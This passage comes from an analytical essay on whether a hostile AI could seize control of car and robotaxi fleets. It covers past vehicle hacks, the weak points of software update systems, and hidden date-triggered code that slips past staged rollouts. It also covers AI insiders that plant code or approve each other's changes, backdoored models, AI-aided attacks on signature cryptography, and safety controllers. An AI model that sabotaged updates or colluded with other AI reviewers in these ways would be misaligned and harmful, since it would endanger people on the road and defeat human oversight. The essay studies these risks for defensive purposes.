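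Even so, very few groups had done this kind of work. Miller complained in his article that, four years after the Jeep hack, only Keen had produced anything similar, although he and Valasek had published more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools. Nobody outside the industry knew how many makers signed the code for their control units, or whether their cars could detect an attack. The short list of successful break-ins may therefore reflect how few people were trying. It doesn't show how often attempts succeed, because researchers rarely present failed attempts at conferences.

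### The Nissan Leaf, 2025

At the Black Hat Asia conference in 2025, researchers from PCAutomotive, a security company based in Budapest, showed that they could turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet while the car was moving. In this respect, the demonstration went further than the original Jeep attack. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they could also control the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn, but it does not give the car's speed.

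Accounts differ on whether the researchers could control the Leaf's brakes. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* says they could, while Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) says they controlled neither the brakes nor the accelerator. Centro is more likely to be right. SecurityWeek's list omits the brakes, and the subtitle of the researchers' own slides, *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025), refers to "critical body elements", which probably does not mean the brakes. If so, the driver of a hijacked Leaf would have to fight the steering wheel but could still stop the car.

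As with the Tesla, the researchers first had to be near the car. They entered the Leaf through Bluetooth, which works only at short range, and needed the person in the car to do something, which TechSpot reports they did not find hard to arrange. After that, they had lasting access from anywhere over the cellular network. Someone who wanted to control a thousand Leafs would first have to get near each one, though not necessarily on the same day.

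PCAutomotive tested one model from one year, so the number of affected cars is uncertain. One of the flaws is in the infotainment unit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalog of known flaws, names the German supplier Bosch as the unit's maker and says that researchers "first identified" the flaw on the Leaf. Suppliers often sell similar parts to several carmakers, so other cars could have the same flaw, although the entry doesn't name any.

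It is also unclear how thoroughly Nissan has dealt with the problem. PCAutomotive began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. When SecurityWeek asked about a fix, Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures. The Spanish catalog published its entry in February 2026, two and a half years after the first report.

### Through the company's servers

The Leaf had been in the news for a different flaw nine years earlier. In February 2016, the security researcher Troy Hunt used a computer in Australia to turn on the heating in a Leaf that belonged to Scott Helme, a security consultant in Britain. Nissan let owners control the climate system from a phone app but never checked whether a command came from the owner, so Hunt did not have to break into the car (Fortune (2016)). He could also read a log of the car's trips. He advised shutting the feature down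 until Nissan could verify who was sending the commands.

This attack took far less work than the Jeep attack and reached much further. Hunt did not need to use a particular phone network or study the car's internal wiring. The flaw was in how Nissan handled commands from the app, so it was not limited to Helme's car. But Hunt could only do what the app could do, and the worst result would be an uncomfortable driver or a flat battery.

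Jason Hughes's 2017 break-in to Tesla's server, which Electrek reported in 2020, followed the same pattern at a larger scale. He could reach a whole fleet but could make the cars do very little. Companies build remote commands for things that owners want to do from a phone, such as unlocking the doors or finding the car in a parking lot. Owners don't want to steer remotely, so a conventional car has no remote steering command for an intruder to use.

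This trade-off runs through the whole record:

| Case | Where the intruder had to be | Control over motion | Vehicles with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2011 | Anywhere | Brakes on or off | Millions |
| Jeep, 2015 | Anywhere on Sprint's US network | Transmission; engine and brakes at low speed; steering in reverse | About 1.4 million |
| Nissan app, 2016 | Anywhere | None | Leafs with the app service |
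| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Near the car at first, then miles away | Brakes | Several versions of the Model S |
| Tesla server, 2017 | Anywhere | Short moves by an empty car | The fleet |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Near the car at first, then anywhere | Steering | The 2020 model, perhaps others |

The two attacks through servers gave access to many cars but very little control over them. Breaking into the cars themselves gave more control, but the Tesla and Leaf attacks required somebody to get close to each car first. The GM and Jeep attacks were exceptions, since both worked at long range, reached dangerous functions and applied to more than a million vehicles. GM's cars remained vulnerable for almost five years, and their drivers were protected mostly by how few people knew about the flaw.

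### One car or many

None of these researchers controlled the motion of two cars at once. The closest they came was making a pair of cars chime in 2011 and, in Hughes's case, moving one Tesla with a command he could have sent to every Tesla.

The lack of a public demonstration of a mass attack should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether one is possible. Researchers usually own one or two test cars, and taking over a stranger's car on a public road is a crime and could easily kill someone. Valasek and Miller found thousands of vulnerable vehicles and deliberately left them alone. A responsible person who had discovered how to brake 100,000 cars together would report it to the maker and demonstrate it on one, so the public record would look the same whether or not mass attacks were possible.

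The demonstrations support a narrower conclusion, that delivering a command to many cars is the easier part of an attack. The 2011 test did it with two cars, and Tesla's server was built to do it with all of the company's cars. What would happen next is untested. An attacker would need commands that work on every model in the group, and some cars would be parked, out of coverage or moving too fast for the commands to work. Some drivers would recover by restarting the car, as the Wired reporter did. The phone company might block the attack within hours, although in 2015 it had advance notice and faced no emergency.

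Disabling many cars at once therefore looks much more plausible than driving them into people. In the formula's terms, the Jeep flaw gave a high *c* (the share of machines that one party can command), at least within the affected models, but a low *f* (the share that commands can force into hitting people). Cutting the transmissions of a few hundred thousand cars at rush hour would still cause crashes.

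### What an AI would find easier

The labor required held back most of these attacks. The Jeep paper took three years of research, and Keen spent several months on the Tesla. Much of that time went into reading unfamiliar software and working out what obscure messages do. AI systems can do this work quickly and on many car models in parallel. Miller said that he and Valasek, who had day jobs, would have given up if they had faced one more barrier. An AI might not tire of the problem, so we can be less confident that one more barrier would stop it.

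An AI would still need hardware to test its attack on. Checkoway and colleagues assumed that an attacker would have a car of the same model, and they ruined many CD players while developing one part of their attack. Copies of a car's software would help, but without a physical car, an attacker could not easily find out whether a command that looks right will turn the wheel. The AI could pay someone to run the tests, or experiment on cars already on the road and risk being noticed.

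The intruders in these cases could barely see the car's surroundings, and faster research wouldn't change that. Valasek and Miller could read a Jeep's position and speed and follow it on a map. PCAutomotive could track the Leaf, listen to the people inside and take pictures of its screen. That is enough to choose a dangerous moment to cut the engine or jerk the wheel, but not to find a pedestrian and aim at them. Aiming takes a live view of the street and a program that can drive. Ordinary cars like these lack both, but a robotaxi has them.

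## Checking who can change a whole fleet's software

An update system removes most of the obstacles that slowed these researchers down, because it is built to replace the software they spent months trying to get around. The danger depends on how many people and programs can alter an update on its way to the cars, and on whether anyone would notice.

### From the supplier to the brakes

Uptane, an open standard for securing car updates, gives the example of a parts supplier that finishes new software for the unit controlling the brakes on every model of an SUV. The supplier signs the software and delivers it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to a store of approved software, noting any conflicts with the software on other control units, and its servers then determine which cars should get it.

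The supplier's engineers are the first people who could slip something harmful into this update. Software companies normally record who made each change and ask a second engineer to approve it, so the company could trace a harmful change to the engineer who made it. But somebody would still have to recognize the change as harmful, and a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake.

Next, a build server turns the engineers' readable code into the file that the brake unit runs. Whoever controls that server can add something that isn't in the code the engineers reviewed. Intruders did this to the software company SolarWinds in an attack discovered in 2020. SolarWinds signed the altered update as usual, and thousands of customers installed it. A company can detect such tampering by building the same code on a second, separate server and comparing the two files. This works only if the same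 code always produces an identical file, which takes deliberate effort to arrange.

Testers then run the file on workbenches, in simulators and in test cars. A dishonest tester could pass a bad version, or somebody could swap the file after the tests. Comparing the approved file with the released file would expose a swap.

The signed update then goes to the distribution servers. The people who run them, or an intruder, as Jason Hughes was at Tesla, can't change the file without invalidating its signature. They can still choose which cars get which file and when, send an old version, or withhold a fix.

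Finally, the car checks the file and installs it. The car's main computer usually passes the software to the brake unit, which should make its own check because an intruder might already control the main computer. *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* also describes connecting control units to the internet through a gateway as much safer than connecting them directly. After installation, the unit reports which version it is running. That report would expose a clumsy substitution, but harmful software could report the expected version number.

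### What a signature proves

Code signing protects this chain from the moment of signing onward. The maker's computer reduces the update to a short number called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. It then combines the hash with a secret number, the signing key, to produce the signature. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.

RSA, one of the most widely used methods, shows how this is possible. The maker picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *N*. In simplified form, the signature *s* on a hash *h* is

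*s* = *h*^*d* mod *N*

and the car accepts the update if

*s*^*e* mod *N* = *h*

Here "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. The number *e* is public, and *d* is the secret signing key. Anyone who knows the primes *p* and *q* can easily work out *d*, so *d* stays secret only as long as nobody can split *N* into those two primes.

A thief who copied *d* could sign anything, from anywhere, for as long as cars trusted the key. Careful makers therefore keep *d* in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files on request but never releases the key. An intruder in the maker's network may still be able to send the device a harmful file to sign, but loses that ability once the maker removes them.

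Makers can also require several people to approve each release. If a release needs signatures from any three of five key holders, a thief needs three keys, and the company can lose two and still sign releases. The extra signatures add little, though, if each person simply approves a hash on a screen without knowing how the file was produced.

Old software is also a risk, because its signature stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in it. An attacker could send cars a genuine version from two years ago and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, a car can store the highest version number it has installed and reject anything lower. This makes undoing a bad update slightly harder, because the maker must reissue the old software under a higher version number.

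### Splitting the keys

According to *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), a set of slides on the design, update systems before Uptane offered either updates tailored to each vehicle on demand or resilience against a break-in, but not both. Which one a maker got depended on where it stored its keys. Tailoring updates on demand requires a key on a server that is always connected, where an intruder might get at it. A key kept offline is safer, but a person has to fetch it each time, which is impractical for thousands of cars with different parts.

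Uptane uses both offline and online keys. Its image repository holds a list, signed with offline keys, of all the software that the maker has approved for every control unit. Its director repository, which uses online keys, specifies which items from that list each car should install. The chipmaker Renesas explains that offline keys are harder to steal remotely because using them requires physical access. A control unit that makes the full set of checks installs software only if the two repositories agree.

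| What the attacker controls | What a unit that makes every check would install |
|---|---|
| The director's online keys | Only software that the maker has already approved, perhaps in a bad combination |
| The image repository's offline keys | Nothing new until the director tells the car to install it |
| Both | Anything |

This is a large improvement, but not every control unit can make every check. Some small ones can reasonably verify only the director's signature. An attacker who has the director's key and can send messages on the car's internal network might need nothing else to change the software on these units. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* adds that such a unit has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key", so the maker can't reliably tell it to stop trusting a stolen one. A carmaker could follow Uptane and still be exposed if its brake or steering units were among them.

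The design also does not protect against a harmful file that the supplier wrote, the maker approved and the director sent out in the normal way.

### Forty cars instead of four thousand

A staged rollout is meant to catch bad updates that have passed every earlier check. Suppose an operator has 4,000 cars and sends each update to 1% of them first. A bad update then reaches 40 cars, and the other 3,960 keep running the old software while the operator watches for problems. If none appear, the operator might widen the release to 10% and then to the whole fleet.

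How well this works depends on how often the fault appears. If each car shows it on average once every 100 days of driving, the chance that at least one of the 40 cars shows it on the first day is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Within a week, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^280, or about 94%. If each car shows it on average only once every 10,000 days, the chance of seeing it in that week is about 3%, but it would appear somewhere in the fleet every two or three days once all 4,000 cars had the update.

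These sums hold only if the fault is as likely to appear during the trial as afterwards, and an attacker can make sure that it isn't. If harmful code does nothing until a set date, the first 40 cars behave normally, as do the next 400, and the operator sends the update to the whole fleet. On the set date, all 4,000 cars change their behavior together. The staged rollout has not reduced the number of cars exposed, and it may have made the operator more confident in the update.

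An operator can look for such code by setting the clocks of test cars forward, but the trigger could instead be a place or a message from a server. The operator can also keep some cars permanently on the previous version. If a tenth of the fleet were held back, 400 cars would escape the harmful code, unless the previous version also contained it.

### Three bad updates

Companies have sent out several bad updates by mistake, and these are the best evidence of how far and how fast one can spread.

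On October 10, 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for its plug-in hybrids. Wrangler 4xe owners soon reported sudden losses of power while driving, and some cars stopped working altogether (*Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles. The update had disrupted communication between the telematics unit and the computer that controls the hybrid engine, so that computer could reset itself while the car was moving.

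A fault in the telematics unit's software cut the engine's power, although nobody designed the unit to do that. This is stronger evidence of what a software update can affect than any of the researchers' demonstrations, because it happened to thousands of customers' cars on ordinary roads. It tells us little about whether someone could steer cars at people, since the Jeeps lost drive power and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

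The company's customer-service records of the problem begin on the day of the release, but it did not open an investigation until October 14, when NHTSA called to say it had more than 200 complaints. While still developing the final repair, the company stopped the power losses by changing what FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) calls the "backend policy", apparently a setting on its servers. This changed how the cars behaved without a visit to a dealer, which was good for the owners, but it also means that code signing may not cover everything that can affect a car.

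Rivian, which makes electric pickups and SUVs, caught its own mistake much sooner. On November 13, 2023, it released an update that left some owners with blank central screens. A Rivian employee quoted by InsideEVs blamed "a fat finger," saying somebody had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. Rivian canceled the update within two hours, after 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Drivers of those vehicles could lose control of the windshield defroster, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). Rivian released a corrected version two days later and had repaired every affected vehicle by November 19.

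Rivian was partly lucky that owners had to start the installation themselves, because most had not done so when the company withdrew the update. Robotaxis don't have individual owners whose delay in installing an update would limit its spread in this way.

The largest accident, in July 2024, hit Windows computers rather than vehicles. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software, which made them crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was available for only 78 minutes.

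CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but a computer stuck in a loop of crashes can't easily download a repair. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the failure. An attacker who wanted to disable a fleet for a long time would presumably try to cause a similar loop of crashes.

The faulty file contained data that the existing program used to detect threats. CrowdStrike released it in July, relying on tests from March. The company later added tests, release stages and acceptance checks for files of this kind (CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024)). Driverless cars also depend on data, such as maps, settings and lists of road closures, which may change much more often than their software. An operator that releases software in careful stages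 but sends maps to every car at once could still send a faulty map to the whole fleet.

### When the insider is an AI

Human insiders have always been able to abuse an update system, but each usually controls only one step, and a conspiracy needs several people to keep a secret. AI weakens both protections because one system can do many people's jobs.

An AI that writes part of a fleet's software could add harmful code that the company then signs. Signing wouldn't prevent this, because a signature proves only where software came from. The main protection would be the engineers who review the code, and they may struggle if the AI writes far more than they can read closely.

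Many companies will be tempted to have an AI review changes as well. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of harmful changes, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. Two copies of the same hostile model would not be independent. One copy could recognize what the other had done and approve it, so two approvals would give the company no protection. The same applies if AI systems run the tests or hold some of the keys for signing a release.

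An AI that drives the cars itself is the hardest software to check. A driving model is a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numbers. Reviewers can't search it for a line of code that changes its behavior after a certain date, so they have to judge it mostly by how it behaves in tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The experiment shows that someone who controls a model's training could plant a hidden trigger and that later training might not remove it. The researchers used language models and planted the behavior themselves, so their result isn't evidence that driving models develop such triggers on their own.

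An AI insider would still face obstacles to sabotaging a fleet's software. It might have access to the code for only one control unit, or never find out which tests its code must pass. A company can also prevent whoever writes the software from releasing it. There is no known case of an AI sabotaging a fleet's software in this way. But a company that lets one model write, review, test and release its updates would be removing these obstacles.

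### Old keys and new codebreakers

An AI outside the company would have to steal a signing key, find a flaw in the update system or break the mathematics behind the signatures. In 2026, AI systems made striking progress on that mathematics.

Cryptographers published the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two primes, to test how large a number anyone could factor. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored one of 862 bits, a record at the time (Cook, in *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor one of 896 bits (Ivezic, 2026, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis (2026) published the two primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

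*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the factoring job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Those figures imply that about 1,100 GPUs were running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them and did not need a new method.

This matters for fleets because some older devices still rely on 1024-bit RSA keys. By the usual formula for the running time of the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. Factoring it would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. A government or a large technology company could do this, and so could an AI that had taken over a big enough data center. By the same formula, a 2048-bit key is about a billion times as hard to break as a 1024-bit one, so it remains far out of reach of this approach.

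Forging a signature may not require factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports a technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. By November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had made 1024-bit signatures even easier to forge and found an easier way to factor the keys, though 2048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

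Makers should therefore stop trusting 1024-bit signing keys. A forger could produce updates that cars would accept as real, and a hardware security module wouldn't prevent this, because the forger doesn't need access to it. There seems to be no public count of the vehicles that still accept such keys. Robotaxis are recent designs and probably use longer ones. Short keys are more likely in older cars, many of which can't receive new driving software over the air, and in small control units that nobody has redesigned for years. A forger would also have to deliver the update, by controlling a server or by breaking into the car first.

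A newer discovery could matter much more. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published their methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of methods for signatures. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes his remark and a British assessment that there is "no immediate threat".

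Most existing vehicles probably rely on one of these families to check their updates. The public statements don't make clear whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature, rather than read secret messages, or how much computing forgery would take. If forgery became practical at today's key lengths, it would matter much less who holds the signing key.

The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. A car needs an update before it can accept the new kind of signature, and that update must be signed with the old kind. Carmakers therefore have to finish the change while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because afterwards a forger could send the same sort of update. Some control units can't change at all because their public key is fixed in hardware. Google's *Tracking the Cost of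 Quantum Factoring* notes that replacing signatures is especially urgent in some uses where public keys are fixed.

The new methods may also have weaknesses. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics used in two of the main US post-quantum standards, one of which is for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found the attack far from practical and recommended continuing the move to the new methods. It also urged designers to make each method easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to switch methods as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them. For a car that may be on the road in 2040, planning for a switch seems safer than relying on one method.

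### The same skills on the defenders' side

So far, defenders have been the first to use many of these discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the details and began moving their own systems. They now plan to finish the move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The defenders' head start may be short, because another laboratory might make the same discovery and keep quiet.

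AI can also find weaknesses in a method before anyone depends on it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The model worked partly on its own, with occasional human guidance (Anthropic). Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would make up for the attack, but would also remove much of the method's appeal. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) cautions that this result differs greatly in quality from another that Anthropic published at the same time, on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. Finding a flaw in HAWK while it is still a proposal does far less harm than finding it once ten million cars rely on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptographic methods,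 because the world is already replacing its old ones.

Most break-ins exploit mistakes in software rather than in mathematics, and a fleet's owner is much better placed than an outsider to find those mistakes. The owner has the original code, detailed designs and as many test cars as it needs, while an outsider may have only a finished file and one car. An AI could search every update for flaws before release. It could also help find dormant code by listing the parts of a program that never ran during testing and working out what would make them run. A hidden date check is much easier to find this way than by waiting for it to take effect on the road. This method doesn't work on a neural network, because most of the network's numbers take part in every decision.

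The owner can also repair the whole fleet once it knows about a flaw. Rivian took less than a week to fix one, and Tesla took ten days in 2016. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner has missed, and a fix for a supplier's part may have to wait for the supplier. Cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk (NSA). If one company updates a modern fleet over the air, using AI to search for flaws may well help the owner more than an outside attacker. Owners of older cars with fixed keys and slow repairs will probably be worse off.

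AI tools help less against an AI insider, because the AI that inspects the code could itself be the insider. A company can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer to inspect updates, and by giving that model no power to change or release them. People would still have to read its reports and be willing to delay an update because of them.

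## Checking what software can force a vehicle to do

An intruder who can replace a car's software is still limited to the car's existing motors, valves and wiring. Drive-by-wire means steering, braking or acceleration that a computer can operate by electrical signal. In most new cars, a computer can operate all three to some degree, but cars vary widely in how much force the computer can apply and whether the driver can overcome it.

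Some limits on the computer are physical, such as the strength of a motor, and no update can change them. Others are in the firmware, or built-in program, of a separate control unit, such as the one that runs the steering. An intruder who had reprogrammed the car's main computer would have to reprogram that unit too. A limit is weakest when it is in the same software that sends the commands, because one update could both remove the limit and send the command it blocked.

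### An ordinary car

Electric power steering adds a motor to a mechanical system that also works without it. When the driver turns the wheel, a sensor measures the twist in the steering shaft, and a control unit works out how hard the motor should help. Lane-keeping systems use the same motor by sending the control unit requests over the car's internal network. The control unit normally carries out these requests only up to a limit set in its firmware.

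*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which Europe, Japan and many other countries apply, requires that drivers be able to override steering assistance at any time. For systems that correct the car's path or swerve in an emergency, overriding them must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 meters, that is a torque, or turning force, of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton-meters. Most adults can manage this with one hand. The United States does not apply the regulation, although many makers sell similar steering systems there.

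The 50-newton cap governs how the approved system behaves, and the motor itself is much stronger, because it has to turn the front wheels of a parked car. Suppose the motor can push the rack, the bar that turns the wheels, with 8,000 newtons, and the rack moves 5 centimeters for each full turn of the steering wheel. Ignoring friction, that push is equivalent to

8,000 × 0.05 ÷ 2π ≈ 64 newton-meters

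at the steering wheel. The driver would need about 340 newtons at the rim to resist it, nearly seven times the cap, and many drivers would lose. So the driver's ability to win depends on the steering unit's firmware. While that firmware is intact, an intruder in the main computer can only nudge the wheel.

Even a nudge can be dangerous if the driver reacts late. A car 1.9 meters wide, centered in a lane 3.6 meters wide, has 0.85 meters to spare on each side. A gentle sideways acceleration of 1 meter per second squared would carry it to the edge of the lane in √(2 × 0.85 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds. An alert driver could probably steer back in time, but one looking at a phone might not.

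Drivers have less power over the brakes. In most cars, the pedal pushes fluid to the wheels, which works without electricity. But the stability-control unit also has a pump and valves that can brake each wheel separately or release its pressure, and a driver can't undo unwanted braking by pressing the pedal. This is why the researchers in 2010 could apply or release brakes whatever the driver did. In some newer cars, the pedal mainly sends a signal, and valves reconnect it to the brakes if the electronics lose power. This backup protects the driver if the control unit stops working, but not if the unit is running harmful software.

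The accelerator pedal in a modern car is only a pair of sensors. The engine computer reads them and sets the engine's power. In a design that German carmakers developed together, another part of the computer's program calculates how much torque the pedal position justifies and cuts the power if the engine produces more. A separate chip repeatedly gives the processor small test problems to check that it is calculating correctly. The torque check is in the same firmware as the program it checks, so an intruder who replaced one could replace both. The chip might not catch this, since a working processor can run harmful code and still pass the tests.

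A driver whose car accelerates unexpectedly can usually still stop it. If the engine can accelerate the car at 3 meters per second squared and the brakes can slow it at 9, braking against full power slows it at about 6. From 30 meters per second (67 mph), the car would stop in 75 meters instead of 50. The margin is smaller in a fast electric car, and it disappears if the intruder also controls the brakes. Switching the car off may not help, because in many cars the start button and gear selector only send signals to a computer.

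### Cars with no mechanical link to the wheels

A few recent models, including Tesla's Cybertruck and Nio's ET9, have steer-by-wire, with no shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors measure how the driver moves the steering wheel, and a computer uses those measurements to control the motors that turn the road wheels.

In such a car, the driver cannot turn the road wheels by force. The United Nations regulation still requires that the driver be able to override steering assistance, but the override works only if the software follows the driver's input. If the software ignored that input, the driver would have to rely on the brakes.

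The regulation requires backups to make up for the missing shaft. If part of the control link fails, the steering must still perform as well as an intact system. If the link's power source fails, the car must still complete at least 24 figure-eights at 10 kilometers an hour, with each loop 40 meters across. That is about 6 kilometers of driving, enough to get off a busy road. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a further amendment in June 2025 to clarify the steer-by-wire requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 03 series of amendments* (2025).

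Unless it specifies otherwise, the regulation assumes that the steering has no more than one failure at a time. This is reasonable for worn or broken parts, which seldom fail together, but not for an attack, because an intruder could send the same harmful software to the main system and its backup.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis have even more backups, because nobody aboard is expected to take over. *Waymo's Backup Systems*, from Let's Talk Self-Driving, an educational campaign that Waymo started, describes a complete second braking system and two steering motors, either of which can steer the car alone. The motors have independent controllers and separate power supplies. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the driving computer to two independent engines that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other develops a fault.

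These backups protect against broken parts. They would not help if both halves of the computer ran the same harmful update, and in a hijacked car they would keep the steering and brakes working for the hijacker.

In an ordinary car, the steering unit can protect the driver by limiting the computer to small corrections. A robotaxi's steering unit can't set that limit, since nobody else is steering. It can still reject commands such as full lock at freeway speed, but it has to accept every turn that normal driving requires. Passengers can ask the car to pull over, but that request goes to the software. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals.

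Waymo's cars run the whole driving system on board, so the company's servers don't steer them from moment to moment. This makes an intruder's job harder, because someone who took over the servers would have to change the software in the cars before they could make them drive at people.

### What could overrule a hostile main computer

An independent safety controller is a separate computer or circuit that can limit or stop a machine regardless of commands from its main software. To work even when a hostile AI controls the main computer, it needs its own way to sense the road, a connection to the brakes that the main computer can't block, and software that the fleet's usual update servers can't rewrite. Several existing safety systems meet some of these conditions.

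In many ordinary cars, automatic emergency braking comes fairly close to being an independent check on the driving software. A camera or radar unit with its own firmware detects an obstacle and signals the brake unit to slow the car. But the signal usually travels over the car's shared internal network. The system also yields when the driver deliberately steers or accelerates, and it detects those actions only through messages from other units. The Jeep hacked in 2015 switched off its collision-prevention system when it received contradictory commands. In newer designs, emergency braking may run on the central computer, where a single update could change both the braking and the driving. Emergency braking would probably save some pedestrians from a hijacked car, but it isn't reliable protection.

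Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an additional check in the company's driving software, in which a separate onboard layer verifies the path that a machine-learning model generates for the car. If the layer recognizes a path as dangerous, it could stop a driving model that misbehaves, even one with a hidden trigger.

The layer's independence is uncertain. Waymo also writes that the model underlying its driving software produces both paths and signals for validating them. The layer may therefore rely partly on the model's output to determine what is on the road. If the model omitted a pedestrian, the layer might approve a path through them. An intruder who could replace the model could presumably replace the layer too, unless Waymo protects the two with different keys.

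The backup collision-avoidance systems that Let's Talk Self-Driving describes look more promising. They constantly scan the road and are independent of the main system. However, if they receive updates from the same servers under the same signing key, they would protect against faults in the main computer but not against an intruder who controls the update system. No robotaxi company appears to have published enough detail to show that its safety controller meets all three conditions.

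### Advice and driving from afar

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely, and an intruder might seem to have an easier way in through them. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these workers. He warned that hostile actors who physically took over an overseas remote-assistance center might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026)).

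Whether a hostile AI could turn driverless vehicles into weapons depends on what their remote staff can do. In remote assistance, staff advise a vehicle that keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, a person or program steers and brakes the vehicle directly over a network. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* makes the same distinction in rules adopted in April 2026. Under those rules, a remote driver performs at least part of the real-time driving, while a remote assistant gives information or advice.

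Most of the companies told Markey in their letters that they offer only assistance. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that neither Aurora's staff nor an outsider can remotely steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks. May Mobility wrote that its assistants have no access to the drive-by-wire systems, and Motional wrote that its cars cannot hand over driving authority to a remote operator. Nuro and Zoox gave similar accounts.

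In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. When a car's software has low confidence about something, it sends a question to the next available assistant, and it can use or reject the answer. Each exchange usually lasts seconds. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. It had never used the tool outside training.

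Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a robotaxi directly, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. They can also change its destination, nudge it forward or backward and reboot its systems. The speed limit matters because a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. If the car itself enforces the limit, an intruder at a stolen workstation couldn't exceed it, but one who had changed the car's software could.

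Delay makes fast remote driving difficult. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 meters in 300 milliseconds. Someone steering by video would react to an old picture, and the steering command would then take time to reach the car. The delay hardly matters when a remote operator only gives the car advice, and it would not hinder altered software inside the car.

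#### Can a car refuse bad advice?

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The office treats the incident as evidence that assistants have significant power over the cars.

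The case shows that a wrong answer from an assistant can make a robotaxi break an important traffic law near children, but not that an assistant could make one hit a child it can see. The car avoids visible people on its own, while the assistant resolves ambiguous situations. An intruder posing as an assistant could therefore cause dangerous mistakes, but would have much more trouble aiming a car at someone.

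A car that can reject a hijacker's advice can also reject good advice from its owner, which can cause trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that during San Francisco's 2025 blackout, the cars may have found none of the remote assistants' suggestions acceptable.

#### Choosing a destination

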